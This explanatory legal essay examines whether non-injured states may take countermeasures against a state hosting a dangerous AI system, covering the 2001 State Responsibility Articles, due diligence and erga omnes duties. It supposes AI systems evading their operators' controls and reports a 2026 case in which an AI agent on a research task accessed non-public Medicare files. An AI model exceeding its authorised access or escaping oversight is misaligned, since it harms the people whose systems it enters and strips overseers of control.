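# Obligations owed to all states and countermeasures by non-injured states, applied to states that host dangerous AI systems

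## Background: wrongful acts, injured states and countermeasures

In international law, a countermeasure is a non-forcible act that would normally be unlawful but is excused because it responds to another state's earlier breach and aims to make that state comply. Ordinarily, the state injured by the breach takes countermeasures against the state that committed it. The law is much less settled on whether a third state that was not itself injured may do so.

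Suppose a dangerous AI system runs from the territory of state H or under its jurisdiction, which makes H the host state. A system is dangerous if it causes, or seriously risks causing, significant harm outside the host state, either because somebody misuses it or because its operators have lost control of it. This system has harmed a second state, V, for example by knocking out its payment network. A third state, T, is unharmed but has asked H to shut the system down, without success. May T now break one of its own obligations towards H to put pressure on it?

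### What makes an act wrongful

The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a text of 59 provisions called the 2001 Articles for short. The Commission is a body of 34 experts that advises the United Nations General Assembly on codifying and developing international law.

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations.

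Under the rules of attribution, a state's conduct includes that of its ministries, courts, regulators and provincial governments. It ordinarily does not include a private company's conduct, unless the company exercises governmental authority, acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or does something that the state later adopts as its own. So if a private laboratory in H runs the dangerous system, the laboratory's conduct is not automatically H's.

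H can still be responsible for its own conduct. In its commentary on the Articles, the International Law Commission (2007) gives the example of private individuals who seize an embassy. The host state is not responsible, as such, for their acts, but it is responsible for its own failure to protect the building or regain control of it. The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, reasoned in the same way in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Where a state has a duty to regulate private emitters with due diligence, it can be responsible for failing to regulate them even if their conduct is not attributed to it. (Due diligence requires the state to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but not to guarantee the result.) The Court added that the wrongful act is the breach of the duty, not the emission itself. If that reasoning carries over to AI,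 H's wrongful act would be what it did or failed to do about the system, not the system's output.

Article 2 deliberately omits any requirement of damage. The International Court of Justice said in the climate opinion that an attributable wrongful act is enough for responsibility "whether the act causes harm or not". Causation becomes relevant when somebody claims reparation. Article 2 has no general requirement of fault either, so whether a breach must be knowing or careless depends on the particular duty. H also cannot rely on its domestic law, because under Article 3 conduct that is legal in H may still be wrongful under international law.

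### Duties, and the consequences of breaking them

International lawyers separate primary rules, which set out states' obligations, from secondary rules, which govern what happens when a state breaches an obligation. For example, a speed limit is a primary rule, while the rules on who may prosecute a speeding driver and what the driver then owes are secondary.

The 2001 Articles contain only secondary rules, which determine when a state has breached an obligation and what follows from the breach. Roberto Ago, who gave the project its basic structure, insisted on separating these from the primary rules, which set the obligations themselves, and the International Law Commission followed that plan throughout. T's legal adviser therefore cannot learn from the 59 articles whether H had any duty to license, monitor or switch off an AI system. That duty, if it exists, has to come from a treaty or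 from custom.

Once H breaches an obligation, the secondary rules apply. H must still perform the duty it breached. It must stop the wrongful act if the act is continuing and, if the circumstances call for it, give assurances that it will not repeat the act. It must also make full reparation for the injury by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, giving "satisfaction" (an apology, for example), or some combination of these.

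Who may insist on all this? The Articles divide the states with a claim into two groups:

- An **injured state**, under Article 42, is one to which the wrongdoer owed the duty individually. A state also qualifies where the duty ran to a group or to all states, if the breach specially affects that state or radically changes the position of every state to which the duty runs. V is the obvious candidate.
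- A **non-injured state**, under Article 48, falls outside that definition but still has a legal interest, because the duty protected a collective interest of a group it belongs to, or ran to the international community as a whole. T may be such a state.

A non-injured state such as T may call on H to stop and to give assurances. It may also claim reparation for V or for whoever else the duty protects, but not for itself. Whether T may back these claims with measures that would otherwise be unlawful is a separate and harder question.

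### What authority the 2001 Articles have

The 2001 Articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they match customary international law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and accept as law. The General Assembly took note of the Articles in 2001 and, as the United Nations records, commended them to governments "without prejudice to the question of their future adoption".

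Much of the text does match customary law, and courts treat large parts of it as a reliable statement of the law. The United Nations' *Materials on the responsibility of states for internationally wrongful acts* (2023) count 453 references by international courts, tribunals and other bodies to the articles, their earlier drafts or the commentaries, up to the end of January 2022. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice applied the rules on state responsibility as well-established custom and cited the Commission's text.

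The Commission described its work as "codification and progressive development", meaning that the text combines existing law with proposals for what the law should become. Governments still disagree about which parts are which. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a record of the debate in the General Assembly's legal committee in October and November 2025, shows that some delegations pressed for a convention while others feared that negotiations would undo what has already won acceptance. The United Kingdom's statement to that committee, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), calls the text a "trusted and dependable guide" but notes that states hold diverging views on how far it reflects customary international law. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*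 (2025) says that "[c]ertain articles go beyond existing customary international law", but does not name them. The Assembly adopted a further resolution on 15 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*, and will return to the idea of a convention in 2028.

T's adviser should therefore check the authority of each article separately. The adviser can safely rely on Article 2, but needs to take more care with the provisions on countermeasures.

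### Retorsion and countermeasures

Suppose T has two ways of putting pressure on H. It could stop sending H development aid, which it never promised. It could also suspend the landing rights of H's airlines under the two states' air services treaty, which allows each country's airlines to land in the other.

Ending the aid is **retorsion**, an unfriendly act that breaks no duty owed to the target. T may do it because of the AI system, because of an election at home, or without giving a reason. Suspending the treaty, however, denies H's legal right to those landings, so T itself becomes a wrongdoer unless it has a justification. T would argue that the suspension is a **countermeasure**, which under Article 22 removes the wrongfulness of the act as against H.

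Whether a measure is retorsion or a countermeasure depends on whether it would breach a duty T owes H, not on how much it harms H. Cutting a large aid programme may do H far more damage than grounding a few flights, but it is retorsion if T has no duty to give the aid. If T had promised the aid in a binding agreement, stopping it early would also need a justification. The International Law Commission lists embargoes among possible acts of retorsion, but an embargo that violates a trade treaty is not one. Politicians call both kinds of measure "sanctions", so the term does not distinguish them. Sorting the planned measures into the two categories is probably the most useful thing an adviser can do early on, since T can use retorsion whatever the answer to the harder questions.

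Countermeasures also differ from the remedy for breach in the law of treaties. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a treaty can entitle other parties to suspend or terminate that treaty. H, however, has complied with the air services treaty and breached a different obligation. In a countermeasure, the duty that T suspends need not concern the same subject as the duty that H broke, although a close connection makes it easier to show that the response is proportionate. The treaty stays in force while T temporarily withholds performance. The adviser should still read the treaty, because states can agree to rule out countermeasures against particular obligations.

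A state that takes countermeasures judges the other state's conduct for itself and bears the risk of being wrong. If H turns out to have broken no duty, T's honest belief that it had will not make the suspension lawful.

### The conditions in Articles 49 to 53

An injured state's right to take countermeasures is hardly in dispute. Chatham House, the London policy institute, traces the practice back to the 1800s and finds little debate that custom allows it. The conditions are these:

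- **Article 49:** the aim is to induce compliance and not to punish; the target is the responsible state alone; the measure is temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- **Article 50:** no threat or use of force, and no interference with fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals or other peremptory norms (rules that allow no exceptions by agreement). Applicable dispute settlement procedures and the inviolability of diplomats and consuls also stay in place.
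- **Article 51:** the measure is commensurate with the injury, given the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake.
- **Article 52:** the state first demands compliance, gives notice and offers to negotiate, although urgent measures to preserve its rights need not wait for the notice and the offer. It suspends the measures once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.
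- **Article 53:** the measures end as soon as the responsible state has complied.

Not all of these conditions are equally well established as customary law. Chatham House considers proportionality well established, but reports that several governments doubted some of the other conditions while the Commission was drafting, and that the procedural steps in Article 52 are among those more likely to be new law than existing custom.

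The Commission also wrote these conditions for states in V's position. Article 49 opens with "an injured State", and Article 51 measures the response against "the injury suffered", a test that is hard to apply to a state that has suffered none. On countermeasures, states in T's position have only Article 54, which preserves their right to take "lawful measures" but does not settle whether these include countermeasures.

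### Duties owed to more than one state

Most international obligations hold between pairs of states. T owes its duties under the air services treaty only to H, so V has no standing to complain if T breaches them. T's claim to standing over H's AI system depends on H having broken a duty owed to a wider group of states.

An **obligation erga omnes** (Latin for "towards all") is a duty that a state owes to the international community as a whole, so every state has a legal interest in its performance. The International Court of Justice gave the standard statement of this idea in the *Barcelona Traction* case, where its examples included the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery.

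An **obligation erga omnes partes** is the treaty version. Each party owes it to all the others, and it protects an interest they share. Only a party can rely on it, so T would first have to check that both T and H have joined the treaty.

A **peremptory norm**, also called *jus cogens*, is a rule from which states may not derogate. Orakhelashvili notes in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC* that the Vienna Convention defines such norms this way and invalidates any agreement that departs from them. For instance, two states could not make a valid treaty to commit aggression against a third.

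Erga omnes status concerns who may complain of a breach, while peremptory status concerns whether states can contract out of the rule. Writers often conflate the two classes, which overlap, but the peremptory class is narrower. Showing that H owes a duty to every state therefore does not show that the duty is peremptory, and standing under Article 48 does not require it to be.

### How custom forms

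Since the 2001 Articles are not a treaty, and Article 54 does not settle the matter, a general right for T to take countermeasures would have to come from custom. The method for identifying custom is fairly well agreed. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), a rule exists if there is a general practice that is accepted as law. The practice and its acceptance as law each need their own evidence.

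The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. It includes what governments say as well as what they do, and a state's practice may carry less weight if it varies. The practice relevant to T is non-injured states withholding something they owed to a wrongdoer. Cutting voluntary aid does not count, because a state needs no special right to do so.

The other element is *opinio juris*, which means that states must follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation, not just habit. Public statements, government legal opinions and diplomatic letters can be evidence of it. Silence can also be evidence if the states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. *Opinio juris* is often the harder element to prove. For example, when a government suspends a treaty and gives only political reasons, it is unclear whether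 it believed it had a legal right to do so.

A state is not bound by a customary rule if it clearly and persistently objected while the rule was forming and maintains the objection, unless the rule is a peremptory norm. H may therefore also be able to argue that non-injured states cannot take countermeasures against it, even if they have that right in general.

### The order of the questions

T's adviser should take the questions in the following order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

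1. Which duty, if any, has H broken? If there is none, T has no countermeasures to consider and is left with retorsion.
2. To whom did H owe that duty? If it was to V alone, T has no legal interest of its own under Article 48.
3. Is T itself injured after all, within Article 42? If so, it may respond in its own right, subject to the conditions in Articles 49 to 53.
4. If T is not injured, does custom permit it to take countermeasures anyway?
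5. If custom does permit them, what conditions must T meet?

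## Which duty has the host state broken?

T can justify a countermeasure only by pointing to an earlier breach by H. No general rule of international law forbids a state to host an AI system as such, even a dangerous one. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI requires each party to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. But *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out that the convention does not specifically address the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. A future AI treaty may go further, but for now T's adviser has to work with older duties that states developed for other dangers.

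H may have broken any of three duties: not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states, to prevent significant harm across borders, and to protect human life. All three require H to make reasonable efforts, but not to succeed, so harm in V does not by itself prove a breach.

### Knowingly allowing harmful use of territory

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and dozens of sailors died. Although nobody established who had laid the mines, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The Court held that every state has a duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory in ways that violate other states' rights.

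The outcome depended on whether Albania knew about the mines. The Court did not presume that it did simply because it controlled the waters. But a victim can rarely gather evidence inside another state's territory, so the Court allowed the United Kingdom to rely on circumstantial evidence. V would need the same latitude, since it cannot inspect H's data centres.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a legal analysis from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, applies the rule to computer networks by asking six questions:

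1. Did the operation adversely affect the rights of a state?
2. Did it come from or through the territory of another state?
3. Would it have been unlawful if that other state had carried it out itself?
4. Did it have serious adverse consequences for the victim state?
5. Did the territorial state know of it, or should it have known?
6. Did the territorial state take all feasible measures to stop it?

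In an imagined scenario, an attacker in State A sabotages an air traffic control system in State B, and an aircraft crashes. State A has strong cyber capabilities and a history of ignoring requests for help. State B asks it to investigate and to shut down particular servers, but State A doesn't answer. CCDCOE concludes that State A seems to have broken its duty. Even if State A knew nothing about the attack before the crash, it very probably knew once it received the request. It cannot use as a defence that its own law keeps officials away from privately owned infrastructure.

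Most of this analysis still holds if the attacker is a runaway AI system. It also suggests that V and T can usefully send H a precise request that identifies the system, the evidence and the action they want. H would then find it hard to claim it did not know about the system.

However, on CCDCOE's reading, the rule does not include a duty of prevention. H must act against harmful operations it knows or should know about, but it need not search its data centres for systems that might later cause harm. The third question can also be hard to answer. Disabling V's payment network would probably be unlawful if H did it, but copying files from one of V's servers is a harder case, because states disagree about whether an intrusion without damage violates sovereignty.

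Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. By 2024, CCDCOE listed twelve that had endorsed it: Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Israel said it had seen states cooperate only voluntarily, without the sense of legal obligation that customary law requires. The United Kingdom argued that states would not have called the duty a non-binding norm if they had already accepted it as binding. New Zealand considered the matter unsettled, and Canada was still studying it. A United Nations expert group had added to the doubt in 2015 by writing that states "should not", rather than "must not", knowingly allow such use of their territory.

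The supporters seem to have the better argument. The Court stated the *Corfu Channel* rule in general terms that don't depend on whether the harm travels by sea or by cable. But T cannot treat the point as settled, and its case is much easier if H is one of the twelve. If T has denied that the duty is binding, as the United Kingdom has, it will struggle to justify countermeasures for a breach of it.

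### Preventing significant harm across borders

The second duty covers the gap that *Corfu Channel* leaves, because it applies before anything has gone wrong. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that states must use all the means at their disposal to avoid activities on their territory, or under their jurisdiction, that cause significant damage to the environment of another state. The duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, which depends on the harm's likelihood and severity. The Court rejected some states' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to its neighbour, and applied it to the climate system, where the harm is global and has many sources.

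This seems promising for AI, where harm may also spread widely and come from several countries at once, but the Court has described the customary duty only as a duty to protect the environment. If a system helped somebody release a pathogen or caused an explosion at a chemical plant, V could fit its claim within that wording, particularly as the Court has long understood the environment to include people's living space and health. A claim about a payment failure would be harder to fit. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm also cover harm to people and property, but only for activities that risk causing harm through their "physical consequences".

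T could argue that environmental law is only one application of a broader principle, because the Court traced the environmental duty to a general no-harm principle and cited *Corfu Channel* for it. This is a reasonable argument about where the law is heading, but no international court has yet applied the duty to harm from software.

### Due diligence and the private developer

If a private laboratory runs the dangerous system, H answers for its own failure to regulate, and the question of attributing the laboratory's conduct to H "does not arise", as the International Court of Justice put it in paragraph 428 of the climate opinion. H's failure can also consist of positive acts. The Court said, for example, that granting fossil fuel licences and subsidies may amount to a wrongful failure to protect the climate. By analogy, T could ask whether H licensed the data centre, subsidised the chips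 or exempted the laboratory from a safety rule.

More than one state may be at fault, since the developer may have its headquarters in one country and rent computers in another. Each state is responsible only for its own failures. But the Court accepted that an injured state may hold one responsible state to account without pursuing the others, so H cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the developer's home state.

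How much due diligence would have required of H depends on the circumstances. *Due diligence in international law* (Besson, 2023) lists the factors that raise or lower the standard, including knowledge of the risk, capacity to act, control over the source of the risk, and the likelihood and severity of the harm. The International Court of Justice uses similar factors.

**Knowledge.** H cannot rely on ignorance of a risk it failed to investigate, because the Court held that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk. The standard of care also rises as knowledge improves, so conduct that was careful enough in 2023 may fall short in 2026.

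**Capacity.** The law requires more of a rich state with experienced regulators than of a poor one. A small country that hosts a foreign company's servers may be unable to evaluate the model running on them, but it can still ask the company for information, attach conditions to the operating licence and, in an emergency, cut power to the servers. The Court warned that limited means do not excuse undue delay.

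**Foreseeability.** H need not have predicted the precise failure. In a March 2026 post on the International Law Blog, Marques argues that AI pushes the law towards objective tests, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the intention behind an opaque system's behaviour. On this view, a state that deploys such a system without adequate testing or supervision should answer for the harm that follows from predictable behaviour. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation of the system might relieve the state of responsibility. Marques is writing about cyber tools that states themselves use, which makes attribution comparatively easy. The same reasoning about foreseeability applies to a private laboratory, but T would still have to show what H's regulators failed to do.

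**Reasonable measures.** H needs legislation, an authority to administer it and real enforcement. Due diligence can also require H to assess risks before an activity begins and to notify and consult the states it may affect. Non-binding standards help define what is reasonable, so failing to follow international technical guidance on AI could count against H even though H never promised to follow it. Luo (2026) proposes that states carry out their duty partly through the companies that supply computing power, such as cloud providers, which can identify customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and restrict access. The duty stays with the state that regulates these companies, and Luo does not claim that the companies themselves owe a general duty under international law.

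The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent", and *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) summarises it as a duty on states to do their utmost. But the Court relied on a risk that science had "indisputably established". Experts still disagree about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, so T should not assume that the climate standard applies unchanged to AI. The standard should be more demanding for a system that has already escaped its operators' control, because the evidence of risk is much more concrete.

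Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, would avoid the question of fault by treating cross-border AI harm mainly as a problem of compensation, with nuclear liability conventions, vaccine injury schemes and pooled insurance as models. Such a scheme might pay V faster than any claim against H, but it would not help T justify countermeasures, because strict liability can require payment even when nobody broke a rule.

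### The right to life and the precautionary principle

Druzin and colleagues make the most ambitious case for a duty to regulate AI. They are concerned about human extinction, and they accept that there is no scientific consensus on its probability. They argue in two stages.

The first is the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a state facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not postpone cost-effective measures merely because the science is uncertain. The principle began in environmental law and has since appeared in treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it has become a general principle of international law, that it is broad enough to cover AI, and that it can require a state to act as well as excuse it for acting.

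The second stage uses the right to life to turn precaution into a concrete duty. Human rights treaties forbid states to take life arbitrarily and require them to protect it from others. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this protective duty to natural disasters, a waste site and a reservoir, so the duty applies whether or not a human being is behind the threat. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, extends it to "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues infer from this that states must assess the risks of AI and set up a legal framework for public and private developers that covers licensing, operation, security and supervision.

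The first stage is the weaker one. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice classed precaution as a guiding principle for interpreting and applying other rules, not as a separate obligation. It agreed that a state fails in due diligence if it ignores plausible indications of risk, which helps the argument a good deal. But this concerns how carefully H must perform a duty it already has, and the Court was again discussing the environment. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite contrary authority. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues also suggest that developers should have to prove their products safe, although the International Court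 of Justice declined in its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment to let precaution reverse the burden of proof.

Another objection is about policy. The writer John McGinnis argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks are speculative. Druzin and colleagues answer that waiting makes sense only if a mistake can be corrected later. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, would keep a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. Their argument gives governments a good reason to regulate, but it does not show that governments have accepted a legal duty to do so.

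The second stage has a firmer legal basis, since the right to life is binding law and the duty to protect it plainly covers dangerous private activities. It is less clear how certain the danger must be. In cases about threats to particular people, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk". It is less demanding about dangerous activities, but the waste site and the reservoir in those cases were known hazards close to identifiable people. The Human Rights Committee's explicit endorsement of precaution concerned the environment, and its general comments, though influential, do not bind states.

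It is also unclear whether H owes its duties under the Covenant to people in V, because a state owes those duties to people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad when the activity originates in its territory or under its control. The International Court of Justice was more cautious in its climate opinion. It confirmed that human rights treaties can apply when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad, but declined to decide when that is so. The problem largely disappears for an extinction risk, because H's own population is also in danger and H certainly owes them protection. It matters much more for a system that endangers only foreigners.

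Even if the whole argument succeeds, H can choose among many ways to meet the duty. A state with no AI regulation would be in breach, but a state with a licensing law and a working regulator could reply that it had made a reasonable choice. T would then have to show why that choice was inadequate for this system. The argument also does little to help V in the payment network example, unless the failure endangers lives.

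### When does the breach happen?

Suppose H learns that a laboratory's system has begun to evade its operators' controls, and does nothing. The system has not yet harmed anyone. Has H already breached a duty, or will it do so only if harm occurs? In the second case, T cannot lawfully take countermeasures now, when pressure would do the most good.

Article 14(3) of the 2001 Articles suggests that T must wait. When a state must prevent an event, the breach occurs when the event occurs and lasts as long as the event continues. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in the *Bosnia Genocide* judgment of 2007, where it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The court explained that the duty to act arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The breach happens only when the genocide begins, so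 a state that stood by cannot be held responsible if it never does. On this approach, H must already act against the runaway system, but T cannot yet treat H as a wrongdoer.

The climate opinion seems to support the opposite view. In paragraph 433 the International Court of Justice said that responsibility does not depend on harm, and elsewhere it said that a state commits a wrongful act when it fails to use due diligence to prevent significant harm. But paragraph 433 cannot settle the matter alone, because whether a state has committed a wrongful act still depends on the particular duty. If that duty is to prevent an event, there may be no breach until the event happens. The Court also expressly left the timing of breaches to individual cases, and the General Assembly had asked it about states that had already caused significant harm.

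The two authorities can be reconciled by looking at what each duty requires. Under Article 14(3), a state breaks a duty to prevent a particular event when that event occurs. But it can break a duty to regulate, assess risks or notify other states as soon as it fails to act as required. In 2015, for example, the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken its duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment for a road it built along the San Juan River, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm.

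For a system that has not yet done harm, T should therefore avoid claiming that H "failed to prevent a disaster". T has a stronger claim if it can show that H let the system run without assessing the risk, supervising the operator or warning the states in danger, but courts have developed the duties to assess and notify mainly in environmental cases. *Corfu Channel* is little help at this stage, at least as CCDCOE applies it, because no operation has yet affected V's rights. The right to life is better suited, since on the Human Rights Committee's view a state can violate it even if nobody dies. T thus has a difficult choice between the duty that covers V's loss most directly, which H may not yet have broken, and duties that H may already have broken but that are harder to extend to AI or to people abroad.

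The timing of the breach is easier to determine once harm has begun. CCDCOE treats a failure to stop a hostile operation as a continuing wrongful act for as long as the territorial state takes no steps against it, and countermeasures are available only during that period. If H then takes the measures that due diligence requires, its breach ends even if the system is still causing harm.

### The Medicare incident

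Proving that a state has breached a duty takes much more than showing that an AI incident occurred, as a case from June 2026 illustrates. An agent built by the American company OpenAI got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

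The company took months to disclose the incident. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

Suppose Australia wanted to hold the United States responsible. It would know which company's agent was involved, which many victims of cyber operations never learn. But that would establish only the company's conduct, and Australia would still have to show a failure by the American government.

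Under *Corfu Channel*, Australia would have to show that the US government knew of the intrusion, or should have known, in time to act. The delay in disclosure makes this harder, because if OpenAI told nobody for months, US officials may have had nothing to act on. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra, but what Australian officials knew is not evidence of what US officials knew. Australia would also have to show serious adverse consequences, although Albanese called the direct effects minor. Australia accepts that due diligence is binding in cyberspace, but the United States is not among the twelve supporters of that position that CCDCOE names.

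A claim based on poor regulation would avoid the problem of knowledge, because it would concern what the United States did before June. Australia would then have to identify a measure that due diligence required, such as mandatory testing of agents or prompt incident reporting, and show that American law or enforcement fell short. It would also have to persuade sceptics that the harm-prevention duty covers unauthorised access to data. A state that takes countermeasures must prove all this, and CCDCOE notes that international courts tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence".

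The next case may be easier to prove. The United States now has public notice that an agent given an ordinary research task can break into a foreign government's system, so it would find it harder to call a similar intrusion unforeseeable. If the United States also ignored a specific request from Australia for safeguards, Australia would start to build the kind of record that made State A's position so weak in the air traffic scenario.

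## Is the duty owed to all states?

Even if H has broken a duty, T must show that H owed that duty to T. V can complain that H let a dangerous system disable V's payment network, but T can't make V's complaint its own just because it disapproves of H's conduct or fears similar harm. Outside treaties, T needs an obligation erga omnes, meaning one owed to all states. There is no authoritative list of these obligations. The International Court of Justice has named only a few since 1970, usually in a sentence or two, so T's adviser must judge from these short passages whether a duty concerning AI could qualify.

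### From Barcelona Traction to the Chagos opinion

The concept of obligations owed to all states comes from the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgians who, it said, owned 88 per cent of Barcelona Traction, a Canadian electricity company that a Spanish court had declared bankrupt in 1948. The Court held that Belgium could not claim for harm to a Canadian company. In reaching that result, it distinguished the duties a state owes to another state over the treatment of that state's nationals from those it owes to the international community as a whole. Every state has a legal interest in the second kind "in view of the importance of the rights involved". The Court's examples were the bans on aggression and genocide, and the basic rights of the human person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

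This passage was an aside, since Belgium's claim involved none of the examples. The rest of the judgment matters just as much to T. For ordinary duties, the Court said, a state must first establish its own right to claim, and damage to its interests does not give it one. Belgium therefore could not claim, even though Belgian shareholders had lost money. Similarly, T may lose trade when V's payment network fails, even though H has infringed none of T's rights.

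Mateus points out in *Clarifying Jus Cogens, Erga Omnes and the Place of Third-party Countermeasures in International Law* that the Court did not explain how it chose its examples. All of them are also peremptory norms, which helps explain why writers so often conflate peremptory norms with obligations owed to all states.

Later cases recognized more obligations owed to all states without settling how to identify them. In 1989 Australia made a treaty with Indonesia, which was then occupying East Timor, about the resources of the seabed between Australia and East Timor. Portugal, the territory's former colonial ruler, argued that Australia had violated the East Timorese people's right to self-determination. In *Case Concerning East Timor* (1995), the International Court of Justice agreed that this right has an erga omnes character but refused to decide the claim, because it could not judge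 Australia without also judging Indonesia, which had not consented to its jurisdiction. T should expect the same obstacle, because proving that H owes a duty to all states does not give any court jurisdiction over H. This is one reason why states in T's position consider countermeasures.

The Court's 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel built in occupied Palestinian territory added certain rules of international humanitarian law to the obligations owed to all states, again because of the importance of the rights involved. Its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain had separated from Mauritius, confirmed that the obligation to respect self-determination is also owed to all states. The Court said in 2004 that other states must not recognise or assist the situation created by the wall, and in 2019 that they must cooperate with the United Nations to complete the decolonisation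 of Mauritius. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected in 2004 that *Barcelona Traction* concerned only who may bring a claim and could not support new duties for third states. Neither opinion gave non-injured states a right to take countermeasures.

### Importance and indivisibility

The Court has given two kinds of reason for treating a duty as owed to all states. The more common is the importance of the rights that the duty protects. The other is that states share an interest that none of them owns individually, so the duty cannot be divided into separate duties between pairs of states. For example, H can break an air services treaty with V while honouring an identical treaty with T, but if H pollutes the high seas, it breaches its duty to both.

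The Court has come closest to relying on indivisibility in cases about the treaties against torture and genocide. It observed that often no state could complain if only specially affected states were allowed to. For example, a government that tortures its own citizens may not specially affect any other state.

Importance and indivisibility identify different duties. The duty not to commit aggression is easy to divide into duties owed to individual states, because aggression has an obvious victim, yet it was the first example in *Barcelona Traction*. A rule about waste on the deep seabed is indivisible, but few people would consider it as important as the ban on slavery. Jackson and Paddeu (2026), in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*, read the older cases as requiring a common interest plus importance, indivisibility or both. That reading is sensible, although the Court has never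 put it in those terms.

The International Law Commission (2022) concluded that every peremptory norm gives rise to obligations erga omnes, and that any state may invoke another state's responsibility for breaching one (Conclusion 17). According to the commentary, not every obligation erga omnes comes from a peremptory norm. Rules on common spaces may also produce such obligations, whether or not they are peremptory, particularly under regimes that treat an area as the common heritage of humanity. The Commission cites a 2011 advisory opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated duties to preserve the environment of the high seas and the deep seabed as obligations erga omnes.

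T has little chance of showing that a rule about AI is peremptory. A norm qualifies only if a very large and representative majority of states accepts that nobody may derogate from it. The International Law Commission notes that persistent objections from several states might not prevent a customary rule from forming but might still prevent it from becoming peremptory. No rule about AI is close to having the necessary acceptance, and the states that host the leading developers could probably keep one from becoming peremptory. Ramcharan, in *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns*, argues that threats to the survival of the planet and its inhabitants call for a concept of "instant *jus cogens*". But such a norm would not meet the Commission's test unless most governments accepted it at once.

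In 2022 the Commission observed that every norm the Court had called erga omnes was also on the Commission's list of peremptory norms. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court applied the term to an obligation that is not on that list.

### The climate opinion, step by step

The International Court of Justice dealt with the point in a few paragraphs of its July 2025 opinion. For duties under customary law, it reasoned as follows:

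1. Some participants argued that the Court had already recognised certain duties relevant to climate change as erga omnes, notably in human rights law. The Court recorded this argument in paragraph 439 but did not rule on it there.
2. In paragraph 440 it observed that certain rules on "global common goods, such as the climate system" may produce obligations erga omnes. The only authority it cited was the commentary to Conclusion 17.
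3. It considered that all states have a common interest in protecting global environmental commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas.
4. It concluded that states' duties to protect the climate system and other parts of the environment from greenhouse gas emissions are obligations erga omnes. It singled out the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm.
5. In paragraph 442 it drew the consequence that any state may invoke responsibility for a breach of these customary duties, whether or not the breach has injured it.

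The Court classed duties under the climate treaties separately, as obligations erga omnes partes. Just Security's *Climate-Vulnerable States Vindicated in the Hague* (2025) applies that label to the customary duty too. The difference matters to T because a customary duty binds H even if H has joined no climate treaty, and T can rely on it without being a party to one.

The Court also changed the Commission's wording from common *spaces*, such as the high seas, to common *goods*. The climate system is not a place in the way the high seas are. An advocate for T would emphasize this change, because a computer network is easier to describe as a good than as a space.

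### How far the holding reaches

On a broad reading of the fourth step, the Court decided that states always owe the duty to prevent transboundary harm to all other states, whether or not the harm comes from greenhouse gases. On a narrow reading, they owe it to all other states only when it protects something all states share.

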